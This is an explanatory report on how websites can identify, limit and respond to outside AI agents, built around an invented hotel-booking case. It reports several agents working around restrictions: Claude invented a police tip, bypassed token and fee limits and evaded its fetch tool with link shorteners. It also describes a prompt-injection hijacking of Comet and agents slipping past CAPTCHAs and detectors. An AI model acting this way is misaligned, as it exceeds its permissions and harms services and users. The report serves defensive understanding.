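# How online services can manage AI agents they do not control

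## What does it mean for an outside AI agent to use a service?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking, placing orders or calling another program, with little step-by-step direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with the person typing, and from ordinary software, which cannot work from loose instructions. Agents that operate websites are now consumer products. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a browser feature that can compare products, reserve restaurant tables, fetch receipts and book travel. When Google launched the feature in January 2026, one of its product directors described a family using the agent to open airline and hotel websites and compare prices for a trip, according to Bloomberg's *Google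 Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

Those airlines and hotels did not build the agent. They cannot retrain it, and often they cannot tell whose it is.

For example, a traveller might tell an agent to find and book a double room in Lisbon for two nights from 12 March, at no more than €150 a night. The agent uses a hotel-booking site that lists several thousand hotels, most of which write their own descriptions. The site has customer accounts with saved cards, and it sells some rooms cheaply on non-refundable terms. The case is invented, but products on the market already offer to do everything the agent does in it.

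### The four parties

The traveller is the user, the person the agent acts for, and the booking site is the service. The agent and its operator, the company or person that runs it, are between the user and the service.

A service that confuses an agent's user with its operator, which is easy to do, will misread its own complaints. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, distinguishes the two in its public directory of automated visitors. *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator and classes the access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can direct the agent. If that agent books ten rooms in Lisbon, the site can't tell from the label "ChatGPT agent" in its records whether OpenAI built something that misreads a form or the traveller wanted ten rooms.

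Sometimes the user and the operator are the same person. Anyone can run open-source agents such as Browser Use and Skyvern on a laptop, and when a traveller does so, the site has no company to contact.

### A request from a hosted agent

A hosted agent runs on its operator's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a current example, in which the traveller types the task into ChatGPT and a browser on a remote computer opens the booking site.

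From there the agent works in a loop, which *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes. Software around the AI model, known as the harness, gives the model text drawn from the page's code, a picture of the screen, or both. The model replies with an action. If it is working from text, it names the button or field to click by a number the harness has assigned. If it is working from a picture, it gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. The harness performs the click, the browser sends the resulting request to the site's server, a new page comes back, and the loop starts again.

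When the site requires a login, OpenAI's agent pauses. The traveller enters a password in a form that goes straight to the remote browser, so the password never reaches the model, and the agent then continues in the signed-in session. The agent is designed to ask the traveller for approval in the chat before it confirms a booking or pays.

In this arrangement, every request to the booking site comes from the operator's machine, which the operator can make easy to recognise. Google publishes the network address ranges that its hosted agents use, and those agents include the name "Google-Agent" in their requests. The machines also report unusual configurations. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded about a thousand visits from each of seven agents. OpenAI's hosted agent always reported a computer with 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri.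 Manus, a hosted agent from Meta, reported no fonts and a clock set to universal time.

The remote browser keeps its own cookies and logins and has none of those on the traveller's laptop. A site that normally recognises a regular customer by their device therefore won't recognise the traveller, at least until they sign in.

### A request from a local agent

A local agent runs on the user's own device, often inside the browser. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has one, and a lawsuit has produced an unusually clear public account of how it works. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's use of its store, and in August 2026 a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set out who communicates with whom. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the court's description. With the booking site in Amazon's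 place, it runs like this:

1. The browser on the traveller's laptop fetches a page from the booking site.
2. The assistant inside the browser takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction on the page, and the browser sends any resulting request to the site.

Perplexity's servers never contact the site. "Local" describes where the browser is, and the AI model that makes the decisions may be just as far away as in the hosted case, but the site can't see the traffic between the browser and the model.

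To a service, an agent can look like the person it is acting for. Wang and colleagues note that many agents use a standard browser and identify themselves by its generic name, and that local agents often connect from home networks. In their tests, the technical details revealed by a local agent's browser were mostly those of the computer it ran on. Three different agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Browser Use project, were indistinguishable by this measure on the same Mac. Typing and mouse movements, however, distinguished agents from people very well. The study's human volunteers used their own computers, so none of them matched an agent's technical details, but Wang and colleagues warn against expecting that to hold in practice.

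A single task can also involve both arrangements. Google's agent Gemini Spark can work in the traveller's own browser, with access to every site where the traveller is signed in. If the laptop shuts down partway through the task, Spark may continue in a remote browser. To the booking site, this could look like a known customer leaving in the middle of a search and a new visitor from a data centre starting to look at the same rooms.

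### Two ways in

Both agents above used pages designed for people. The alternative is an interface for programs, usually called an API. The site publishes a list of operations, such as a room search that takes a city, two dates and a maximum price, and a program sends those values and gets data back. On a page, "€140" might be the price per night or for the whole stay, with or without tax, and the agent has to work out which, as a person would. An API can list the nightly price, the total and the tax in separate fields.

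*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the choice between an API and the screen as a trade-off between precise meaning and reach. Many important applications have no complete API that an outsider can use, but an agent that can operate a screen can use almost all of them. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents that browsed ordinary web pages with agents that used an index of the sites' content or one of two program interfaces. The browsing agents scored 9 points lower on average on F1, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right items and penalizes wrong ones. On search tasks, the index and one of the interfaces also cut the amount of text the model had to process to between a half and a fifth of what browsing required. Those models are a year old, so the accuracy gap may well have shrunk. The saving in text should last longer because it comes mainly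 from not loading and reading page after page. But somebody has to build and maintain the interface, so the study describes wide adoption as uncertain.

WebMCP, which Google (2026) opened to testing in its Chrome browser in June, is a compromise in which an ordinary web page declares its own functions to a visiting agent. The agent can call a function that the site has labelled as checkout instead of guessing which button completes a purchase. Google argues that this is more reliable than clicking, where the agent can misinterpret any step.

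*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* advises that agents that switch between APIs and screens should face the same rules on both, because otherwise they can use the screen to get around the controls. For example, if the booking site caps reservations in its API but not on its web page, an agent that reaches the cap can keep booking through the page. It could get around a cap on a separate entrance for agents (an "agent channel") in the same way.

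### Passes, signatures and planted instructions

Authentication means checking that a party is who it says it is, and authorisation means deciding what that party may do. The booking site authenticates the traveller by checking a password, and its authorisation rules let customers cancel only their own bookings.

After the login, the site issues a cookie, a unique string of characters that the browser stores and sends back with each later request, so the site does not have to ask for the password again on every page, as EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) explains. EFF, a digital-rights group, was supporting Perplexity in the Amazon case, but this part is standard web engineering. A login cookie is one kind of token, a digital pass that is issued after a check and determines what its holder may do and for how long.

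A local agent in a signed-in browser uses the traveller's session cookie. It can do anything on the site that the traveller could do without a further check, which might include cancelling next month's trip to Rome. The cookie doesn't indicate that an agent is acting or include the €150 limit.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose to fill this gap with delegation, in which a user grants an agent some of their authority in a form that the service can check. The service would learn that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for and which actions that user has permitted. In their holiday booking example, a traveller could paste card details into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model follows that instruction. They would rather have the booking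 service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

A digital signature proves only where a request came from. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software uses the secret key to compute a code from parts of each request, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key made the code and that nobody has altered those parts since. OpenAI signs its hosted agent's requests this way and publishes the public key on chatgpt.com, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The ticket seller SeatGeek checks these signatures because otherwise anyone could forge a request that looks like ChatGPT's. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, only some requests from its hosted agents are signed, so an unsigned request may still be genuine. A valid signature identifies the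 operator but not the traveller.

Prompt injection gets past all of these checks. It is text planted for an agent to read and obey as an instruction. On the booking site, a hotel could add an instruction to its description, invisible to people, for AI assistants to choose the suite at the non-refundable rate. If the traveller's agent complies, the site receives a booking for a room the traveller never wanted, even though the operator and the customer's account are genuine and the card works.

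### Why better agents are not enough

One could leave these problems to the companies that make agents. They have good reason to fix their agents, and the fixes cost the booking site nothing. OpenAI's agent asks for approval before a payment, which will presumably catch some wrong dates. The latest Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with over 100 contributors, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

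However, the site cannot tell which visiting agents have benefited from their operators' work. A click on "book" looks the same whether or not the agent asked the traveller first. One operator's work also doesn't improve anyone else's agent, and Chan and colleagues point out that checks on AI companies may achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents. South and colleagues add that limits set by a user or an operator are one-sided, because nobody tells the service about them.

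The makers do not promise success either. OpenAI warns that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". Google tells users that they are responsible for what its agent does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". That may settle responsibility between Google and the traveller, but it does not compensate a hotel that has turned away other guests for a mistaken booking. Even an agent that follows instructions perfectly can harm a hotel if its user is dishonest, for example by reserving forty rooms for someone who plans to resell them.

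Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with road traffic, which still needs traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras even though training makes drivers better.

### Attribution, interaction and response

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others, much as traffic lights do for drivers. They give this infrastructure three functions, which roughly correspond to safeguards already familiar from online services.

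| Function | What Chan and colleagues list under it | Nearest familiar safeguard | At the booking site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Tying an agent to a legal identity; certifying its properties; agent IDs | Authentication | Establishing that OpenAI runs the agent and which traveller sent it |
| Interaction | Agent channels; oversight of actions; communication and binding commitments between agents | Permission limits | Letting the agent search freely, but holding a non-refundable booking until the traveller approves |
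| Response | Incident reporting; rollbacks, which void or undo an action | Recourse | Cancelling a booking for the wrong weekend and settling who bears the loss |

The match is inexact in places. Attribution covers more than authentication because it includes claims about how an agent behaves. A site may know whose agent it is dealing with but not whether that agent can handle a date picker. Binding commitments between agents matter little to a site that only needs to sell a room. Recourse has to include compensation, which is not a separate entry in their list.

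The functions also depend on one another. People cannot claim compensation from an operator they cannot identify, and Chan and colleagues expect that undoing some actions may require an auditor to certify that the agent had fallen for a prompt injection. Attribution also has the drawback of requiring information about users, and they accept that some uses of agents should stay anonymous. Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure whether the benefits of any of these tools outweigh the drawbacks.

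A service deciding where to begin can consider how much each measure depends on other parties adopting it. Agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas oversight and rollbacks help even if hardly anyone else adopts them. The booking site could start giving every customer an hour to cancel for free tomorrow without asking any operators, but it needs their cooperation to get agents to arrive with an identity it can check.

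## What can go wrong, and what is lost by turning agents away?

The booking site needs a rough idea of what it is protecting itself from before it spends money on identity checks or cancellation windows. Ten unwanted rooms in Lisbon look the same in its records whether the agent misread a form, ignored a limit, followed a planted instruction or belonged to a thief. These problems need very different remedies. For example, a confirmation page will catch some misread forms but won't stop a thief. The site could also turn every agent away, as several large companies did in the autumn of 2026, but that has its own drawbacks.

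### Honest mistakes

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, reports that Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was on the police site, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might know something about one of the killings.

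Nobody had asked the model for a false murder tip and, as far as the published accounts show, it didn't have to bypass anything to send one. That makes the tip a blunder, though hardly an honest one, because the model invented it.

The tip did little damage. The police found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. But they only looked for it after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained Anthropic had left them uninformed for months. The spam label had kept the tip from investigators but did not show that an AI system had written it. A similar delay would do more harm to a hotel. If an agent booked a room for a guest who didn't exist, the hotel would probably lose the sale of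 that night long before anyone told it about the mistake.

Mistakes inside bank accounts could cost far more, but the evidence for them is weaker. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that unvetted agents were getting into customers' accounts at US banks. Some had attempted actions that appeared to be independent of their users' instructions, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) says that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and that Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

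Even a bank with good records would find these cases hard to judge, because it sees the transfer but not what the customer typed to the agent.

### Getting around a restriction

Anthropic published its own account on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server.
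- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should have held back.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its fetch tool, the software that retrieves web pages for it.

All of this happened in Anthropic's tests or its staff's use of Claude. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Besides the Philadelphia tip, Fortune mentions a government website where the model submitted forms instead of stopping just before that step. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, lists the reuse of access tokens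 among the methods.

Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This should worry a service more than a blunder does, because the service had a control and it failed. Suppose the booking site keeps its trade prices behind a partner login. An agent looking for the cheapest room in Lisbon might try a partner's token it had found elsewhere, though the traveller never asked it to and would be embarrassed to find out.

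The link-shortening cases, by contrast, matter because the limits were on Anthropic's own tool. A shortened link forwards the visitor to another address, so a filter that checks only the shortened address can miss the real destination. A service that relies on an operator to restrain an agent depends on limits like these.

Anthropic calls the real-world impact of the October cases minimal and considers them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. In September, it argued that the misbehaviour in those exercises was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument is reasonable for the exercises but less reassuring about the October cases, because people do use agents to fill in forms and fetch data. But Anthropic presents the October cases as examples,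 so a booking site can't use them to estimate how often to expect the same behaviour.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should protect other people's websites from Anthropic's tests, though not from agents that its customers run.

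Nor is the problem confined to Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September, according to Fortune.

### Hijacked agents

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's Comet, showed how Comet could be hijacked. *Agentic Browser Security* describes how they hid instructions in a Reddit comment and then asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit.

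This was a staged attack on an older version of the product, so it is weak evidence of how easily today's agents can be hijacked the same way. But it shows why the services involved would struggle to notice a hijacking. To Gmail, it looked like a signed-in customer opening an email, and to Reddit, like a member posting a comment. Neither could have caught the attacker by checking the login, because the attacker never logged in to either service.

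### Malicious operators

Some agents cause harm by doing exactly what a criminal operator wants. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, describes a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about a card-theft campaign. Three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. The Alliance warns retailers that this capability is already cheap and widely available.

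This weakens one argument for banning agents. Card thieves ignore such bans, so a retailer that bans Meta's agent is no better protected from them. A bank has a better argument. If its customers routinely give their passwords to software, a login by unfamiliar software is no longer a warning sign, and thieves can pass for customers' agents.

### Volume

Visitors can together burden a service even if each one behaves well, because every page costs money to serve. Most of this burden probably comes from crawlers, programs that visit websites and download their content. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) divides AI crawlers into three types by purpose. None of them is an agent that books rooms, although the type that fetches pages for a chatbot comes close.

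| Visitor | What sets it off | What it might do at the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | An AI company collecting data | Copy every hotel description |
| AI search crawler | A search engine building its index | Copy pages to help answer later searches |
| Assistant's fetcher | A person's question | Read a few pages to find out which Lisbon hotels have a pool |
| AI agent | A person's task | Search, enter the traveller's details and book |

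Published traffic figures mostly don't separate these visitors. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, cites a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots now account for over half of all web traffic. It adds that most of these will be crawlers, and only some will be agents under a person's direct supervision. But in 2025, analyses by Akamai and Imperva, two other companies that filter web traffic, suggested that automated visitors of all kinds made up roughly 50–70% of the total. Either AI bots have since come to make up most automated traffic, which is possible, or an estimate for all bots has been misreported as one for AI bots.

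Counting requests also makes agents look less important than they are. Suppose the booking site lists 5,000 hotels and an agent loads 25 pages to make a booking. One crawler that copies every hotel page once generates as much traffic as 200 agents that each book a room. The crawler brings no sales, and the ADM+S Centre notes that AI crawlers search sites more deeply and intensively than older crawlers did. A site concerned about its server bill therefore has good reason to restrict crawlers but much less to restrict agents.

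Agents can also use up staff time or limited stock. Some of the agents in the Axios report had contacted bank call centres, according to EconoTimes. A thousand page views cost a bank almost nothing, but a thousand phone calls would keep its staff busy for days. Similarly, when an agent reserves a hotel room while its user is still deciding, other guests can't book it.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

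In late September, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, and said that Muse's "continued access" violated its site policies. Amazon had few other grounds for the block, as Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask all automated visitors to stay away, or only those it names, and Muse had no name that Amazon could list. Amazon could also no longer count on the US computer-fraud law after the August ruling in its case against Perplexity. It also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

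JPMorgan Chase followed on 13 October. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. The policy is narrower than his remark suggests. EconoTimes reports that the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, described blocking some services that share customers' login details so that agents can move money. He called this method insecure, and both executives warned that customers could be liable for what an agent does with their credentials. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other apps. JPMorgan also says it is working on a safer way to let agents in.

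By the middle of the month, the list of services blocking agents had grown to include the broker Charles Schwab, the review site Yelp and Delta Air Lines, according to an article in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Users also reported that their agents could no longer access Cars.com or Amtrak, and that Amazon was blocking agents from OpenAI, xAI and a company called Instinct.

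| Company | What it refuses | Reason it gives | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's credentials | The method is insecure and puts clients and the bank at risk | Security |
| Charles Schwab | Agents in customer accounts | Security concerns | Security |
| Yelp | Agents that don't pay for its data licensing programme | Access is for paying agents | Commercial |
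| Delta | Ticket bookings by agents | It has no integration for outside agents | Unclear |
| Amazon | Muse, among others | Muse's access breaks site policies | Disputed |

Delta's entry is uncertain because the accounts differ. The Verge says the airline prevents agents from booking. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, says Delta did not confirm whether it was blocking any particular agent on purpose.

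The operators' main reply is that an agent acts on a customer's behalf. Meta argued that a company that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Perplexity makes a similar argument in court, saying that it acts with its users' permission. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, suggested that he might start a competitor to Amazon. Meta has also signed up Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy as partners, and it is developing a standard called Poppy with the customer-service company Sierra, so that a personal agent can tell a business that it is acting for a customer.

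### Security reasons and commercial reasons

One way to tell a commercial reason from a security reason is to ask what would change the company's mind. Yelp lets agents in if they pay, and payment doesn't make an agent safer, so its reason is commercial. Neely calls Yelp's position a price list rather than a principle. JPMorgan's decision seems to depend on how an agent gets access, and the bank already supports one method that doesn't involve handing over a password, which fits a security reason.

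Amazon's motives are harder to judge. In its case against Perplexity, it claims among other things that Perplexity's agent, Comet, puts customers' data at risk, which is a legitimate concern given what Brave's researchers got Comet to do. But Amazon's own Buy for Me feature purchases other brands' products on those brands' websites, so Amazon evidently thinks automated shopping can be safe enough when it runs the agent itself. Neely suggests a motive that would apply to many businesses. A company that has spent twenty years building a direct relationship with its customers doesn't want an intermediary to answer their questions, keep their data and take a share of the profit.

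Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, even if they are also convenient for the company. But because they are convenient, better safeguards might not be enough to persuade Amazon to let agents in, whereas they have a fair chance of persuading a bank.

### What a refusal costs

Some companies have let agents in. Shopify opened its network of online shops to them at about the time of the blocks. Hong reports that in August the German broker Scalable Capital began letting customers analyse their portfolios and place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

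These decisions show only what the companies expect to gain. Walmart's partnership with Meta shows that it hopes for sales through Muse, but not how many purchases Muse completes or how many of those customers would have gone to Walmart anyway. The benefit to users is even harder for a service to see. EFF points out that automated comparison tools help people find the best deals, but the hour a traveller saves by not comparing hotels doesn't appear in the booking site's accounts. The site may even lose some profit when customers get better at finding cheap rooms.

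A service can still work out roughly what it would need to know. Let *m* be its profit on an order and *q* the share of refused customers who come back and order by hand. Let *e* be the extra share of orders that go wrong because an agent placed them, and *c* the cost to the service of each one. For every order that an agent brings, admitting agents earns *m* − *ec* on average, and refusing them earns *qm*. Admitting them therefore pays when

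(1 − *q*)*m* > *ec*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the booking site makes €20 on a room and loses €200 on a wrong booking. If 60% of refused travellers would come back and book by hand, the site earns €8 more per order by admitting agents, before counting errors, so it can tolerate up to 4 extra wrong bookings in 100. If 90% would come back, the gain falls to €2 and the limit to 1 in 100. A real site would find *q* the hardest number to estimate, but could do so by refusing agents for a random half of its customers and comparing total sales between the two halves.

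The formula is crude, but it partly explains who blocked agents and who didn't. Few people will change banks because their agent can't log in, and a wrong transfer can be very expensive, so a bank has a high *q* and a high *c*. Amazon can presumably count on most shoppers to come back as well. A small shop on Shopify can't, because the agent can buy from a competitor a few seconds later. Yelp's problem may instead be that an agent that reads reviews and ignores the advertisements brings in almost nothing, so *m* is close to zero unless the agent's operator pays.

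The formula uses an average, which hides rare disasters, and it treats admission as all or nothing. Scalable Capital's rules reduce *c* by barring assistants from making withdrawals. According to EconoTimes, some US banks are allowing or considering view-only connections, which would let an agent read a balance but not move money. Such limits give up part of the benefit to avoid most of the potential loss.

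A service can also lose these customers unintentionally. According to InternetUA, Muse ran into checks on Walmart's website even though Walmart is a Meta partner, and Walmart said it had not designed those checks to stop the agent.

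## Can a service tell that a visitor is an AI agent?

The booking site has to recognise agents before it can treat them differently from people. Some agents identify themselves. For the rest, the site has to guess from their requests and clicks. It may mistake an agent for a person, or it may turn away a customer or a partner's agent, as Walmart did with Muse. Researchers have recognised nearly every agent in laboratory tests, but their methods do much worse early in a visit or on an unfamiliar task.

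### Do agents identify themselves?

A service usually cannot tell that a visitor is an AI agent, as far as the agents' documentation shows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents and found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of them. Only seven had a published, stable name and set of network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Six used names like that of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local networks, which made them look like ordinary visitors.

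The index is a limited guide to what a site will see. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the research used public documents, included no experimental testing and stopped at the end of 2025, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose that it is an AI agent. The index also counts products rather than visits, and 13 of its 30 products are tools for automating office work. If most of the booking site's agent visitors came from ChatGPT, the site could identify most of them.

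Operators have a reason not to identify their agents, however. Wang and colleagues sent seven agents to their test website with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots turned on. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and they suspect that Cloudflare recognised Manus because it had identified itself. If sites block only the agents that identify themselves, operators who want their agents to work will stop identifying them. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing requests, makes an agent's identity hard to forge but doesn't help sites detect agents that don't sign their requests.

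### robots.txt is a request

A site can use its robots.txt file to ask particular bots to stay away, or to ask all bots to avoid certain pages, such as the checkout. The file can't stop a program that ignores it or never reads it.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites with various defences and sent 12 tools to them, including six AI agents. The robots.txt file stopped none of the six agents and only one other tool, a scraper that obeys it by default.

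Operators disagree about whether an agent should obey robots.txt. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. In December 2025, OpenAI removed a similar statement about ChatGPT-User, its fetcher for pages that users ask about. In March 2026, Google documented that fetchers of this kind, including Google-Agent, generally ignore robots.txt because a person requested the page. Google's reasoning is fair, since Chrome doesn't check robots.txt when a person opens a page either. But ignoring the file leaves the booking site with no polite way to ask agents to keep out.

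Robots.txt is more useful against crawlers than against agents. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13% of requests from AI bots bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit sells sites a way to charge bots, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but even by its count most requests complied.

### Names and network addresses

Every browser sends its name and version with each request. A developer can make a program send any name, so this signal alone identifies only honest visitors.

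A service can still detect an agent that gives a false name, because browsers reveal the same facts in more than one place and the agent's versions may not match. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each on their own website. In 93% of the requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent, two fields that should have described the same browser did not match. Another agent, Browser Use, sent 89% of its requests with combinations of fields that no real browser would produce. Developers can correct these mistakes, though.

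A network address shows roughly where a request comes from. Few human visitors connect from data centres, so a data-centre address suggests a hosted agent or some other program. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a commercial database labelled 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to hosting companies. For the hosted versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, the figure was only 1–2%, because both send their traffic through home internet connections.

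A crude program can also get past a site's defences if its address has a good reputation. One of Cloudflare's defences let through three simple scrapers that openly gave their names, apparently because the researchers ran them from a university. Many people can also share one address. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a VPN, a service that passes on traffic for many users. A site that blocks such an address because of one agent also blocks everyone else using it.

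### CAPTCHAs and other puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a test meant for people to pass and software to fail. Older versions show distorted letters or ask the visitor to pick out pictures. Many newer ones show only a checkbox or nothing, and score the visitor in the background on signals such as cursor movements, cookies and browsing history.

Today's agents can solve many CAPTCHAs. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo was the most effective single defence against agents, but ChatGPT Agent, OpenClaw (an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer) and Claude for Chrome (Anthropic's browser extension) all got past it. With one of the two AI models tested, Claude for Chrome found the right place to click but failed to click it. With the other, Sonnet 4.5, it passed every defence on the test sites, including two combinations of several defences, as did OpenClaw.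 Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so current agents will probably solve these puzzles more easily.

Criminals can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for their bots, while honest customers have to spend time solving them. Fayolle and colleagues warn that combining several challenges could make a site much harder for people to use.

Some sites make the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. This takes very little computing for one visitor but a lot for a crawler that opens millions of pages. The version that Fayolle and colleagues tested stopped all three simple scrapers but none of the six agents. The calculation may be worth using to reduce load, but it doesn't detect agents.

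### Browser fingerprints

Code on a web page can read a visitor's screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and dozens of other details, which together make up a browser fingerprint. Fingerprints work well for detecting hosted agents because an operator tends to run many copies of the same machine. For example, in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and no other tool did.

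They then trained a program to identify whether each visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool. It was right 60% of the time from the network address alone, 45% from the way the visitor set up its encrypted connection, 93% from the browser fingerprint, and 99% from all three. Some agents have "stealth" settings meant to hide them, but these sometimes made an agent easier to spot because the altered details were inconsistent with each other.

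The 93% is probably higher than a real site would get. The local agents and the people in the study all used the same two Linux laptops, so the program wasn't tested on the variety of computers that customers own. Wang and colleagues, who tested several operating systems and let 56 students use their own computers, got an F1 score of 82 out of 100 from browser fingerprints.

### Speed and pattern of behaviour

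People type and move the mouse more slowly and irregularly than agents do. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents that typed left an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far less than the students did, and other agents pasted the text or filled in a whole field at once. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to the next button, while the students' pointers moved across the page.

Wang and colleagues' detector used these differences to reach an F1 score of 99.9 out of 100 on the same tasks it was trained on. When they trained it on shopping and forum posts and tested it on flight booking, the score fell to 63, so a detector trained on other companies' pages may do badly on the booking site's date picker. Adding browser fingerprints raised the flight booking score to 97.

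Behaviour also takes time to collect. The detector needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute if it also had the browser fingerprint. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes, so a site that relied on behaviour alone might recognise an agent only at about the time it finished its task, such as booking a room. Kang and colleagues identified every visitor correctly from complete visits, but their F1 score after three requests was only a little over 60.

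Some older detectors fail for the simpler reason that they can only label a visitor "human" or "bot". Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 visits by Claude. Three of the four each labelled between 30% and 39% of the visits as human. When the researchers added a third label, "agent", and trained on examples of it, their detectors caught every agent and mislabelled about 1% of people as ordinary bots.

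That result is limited because the detectors recognised traces of Playwright, a popular tool for controlling browsers, rather than anything about how an AI model makes decisions. The traces were hard to hide, and replaying recordings of real people's mouse movements did not prevent detection. But an agent that controls the computer in another way might not leave these traces. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who had no reason to type or scroll, so the detectors could have been identifying agents by their typing and scrolling alone. Choudhary and colleagues tested this by leaving out the typing and scrolling data, and the detectors still caught every agent.

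| Study | Who visited | Best result | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, about 1,000 visits each; 56 students | F1 of 99.9 from behaviour | F1 of 63 from behaviour on an unfamiliar task |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, 6 older tools and people using two laptops; 1,383 visits | 99% accuracy from all signals | 60% accuracy from network address alone |
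| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 visits each; people and crawlers | 100% accuracy | F1 just over 60 after three requests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 agent, 1,025 visits; recordings of people; simulated bots | Every agent caught, about 1% of people mislabelled | 30–39% of agent visits passed as human in three of four detectors with no "agent" category |

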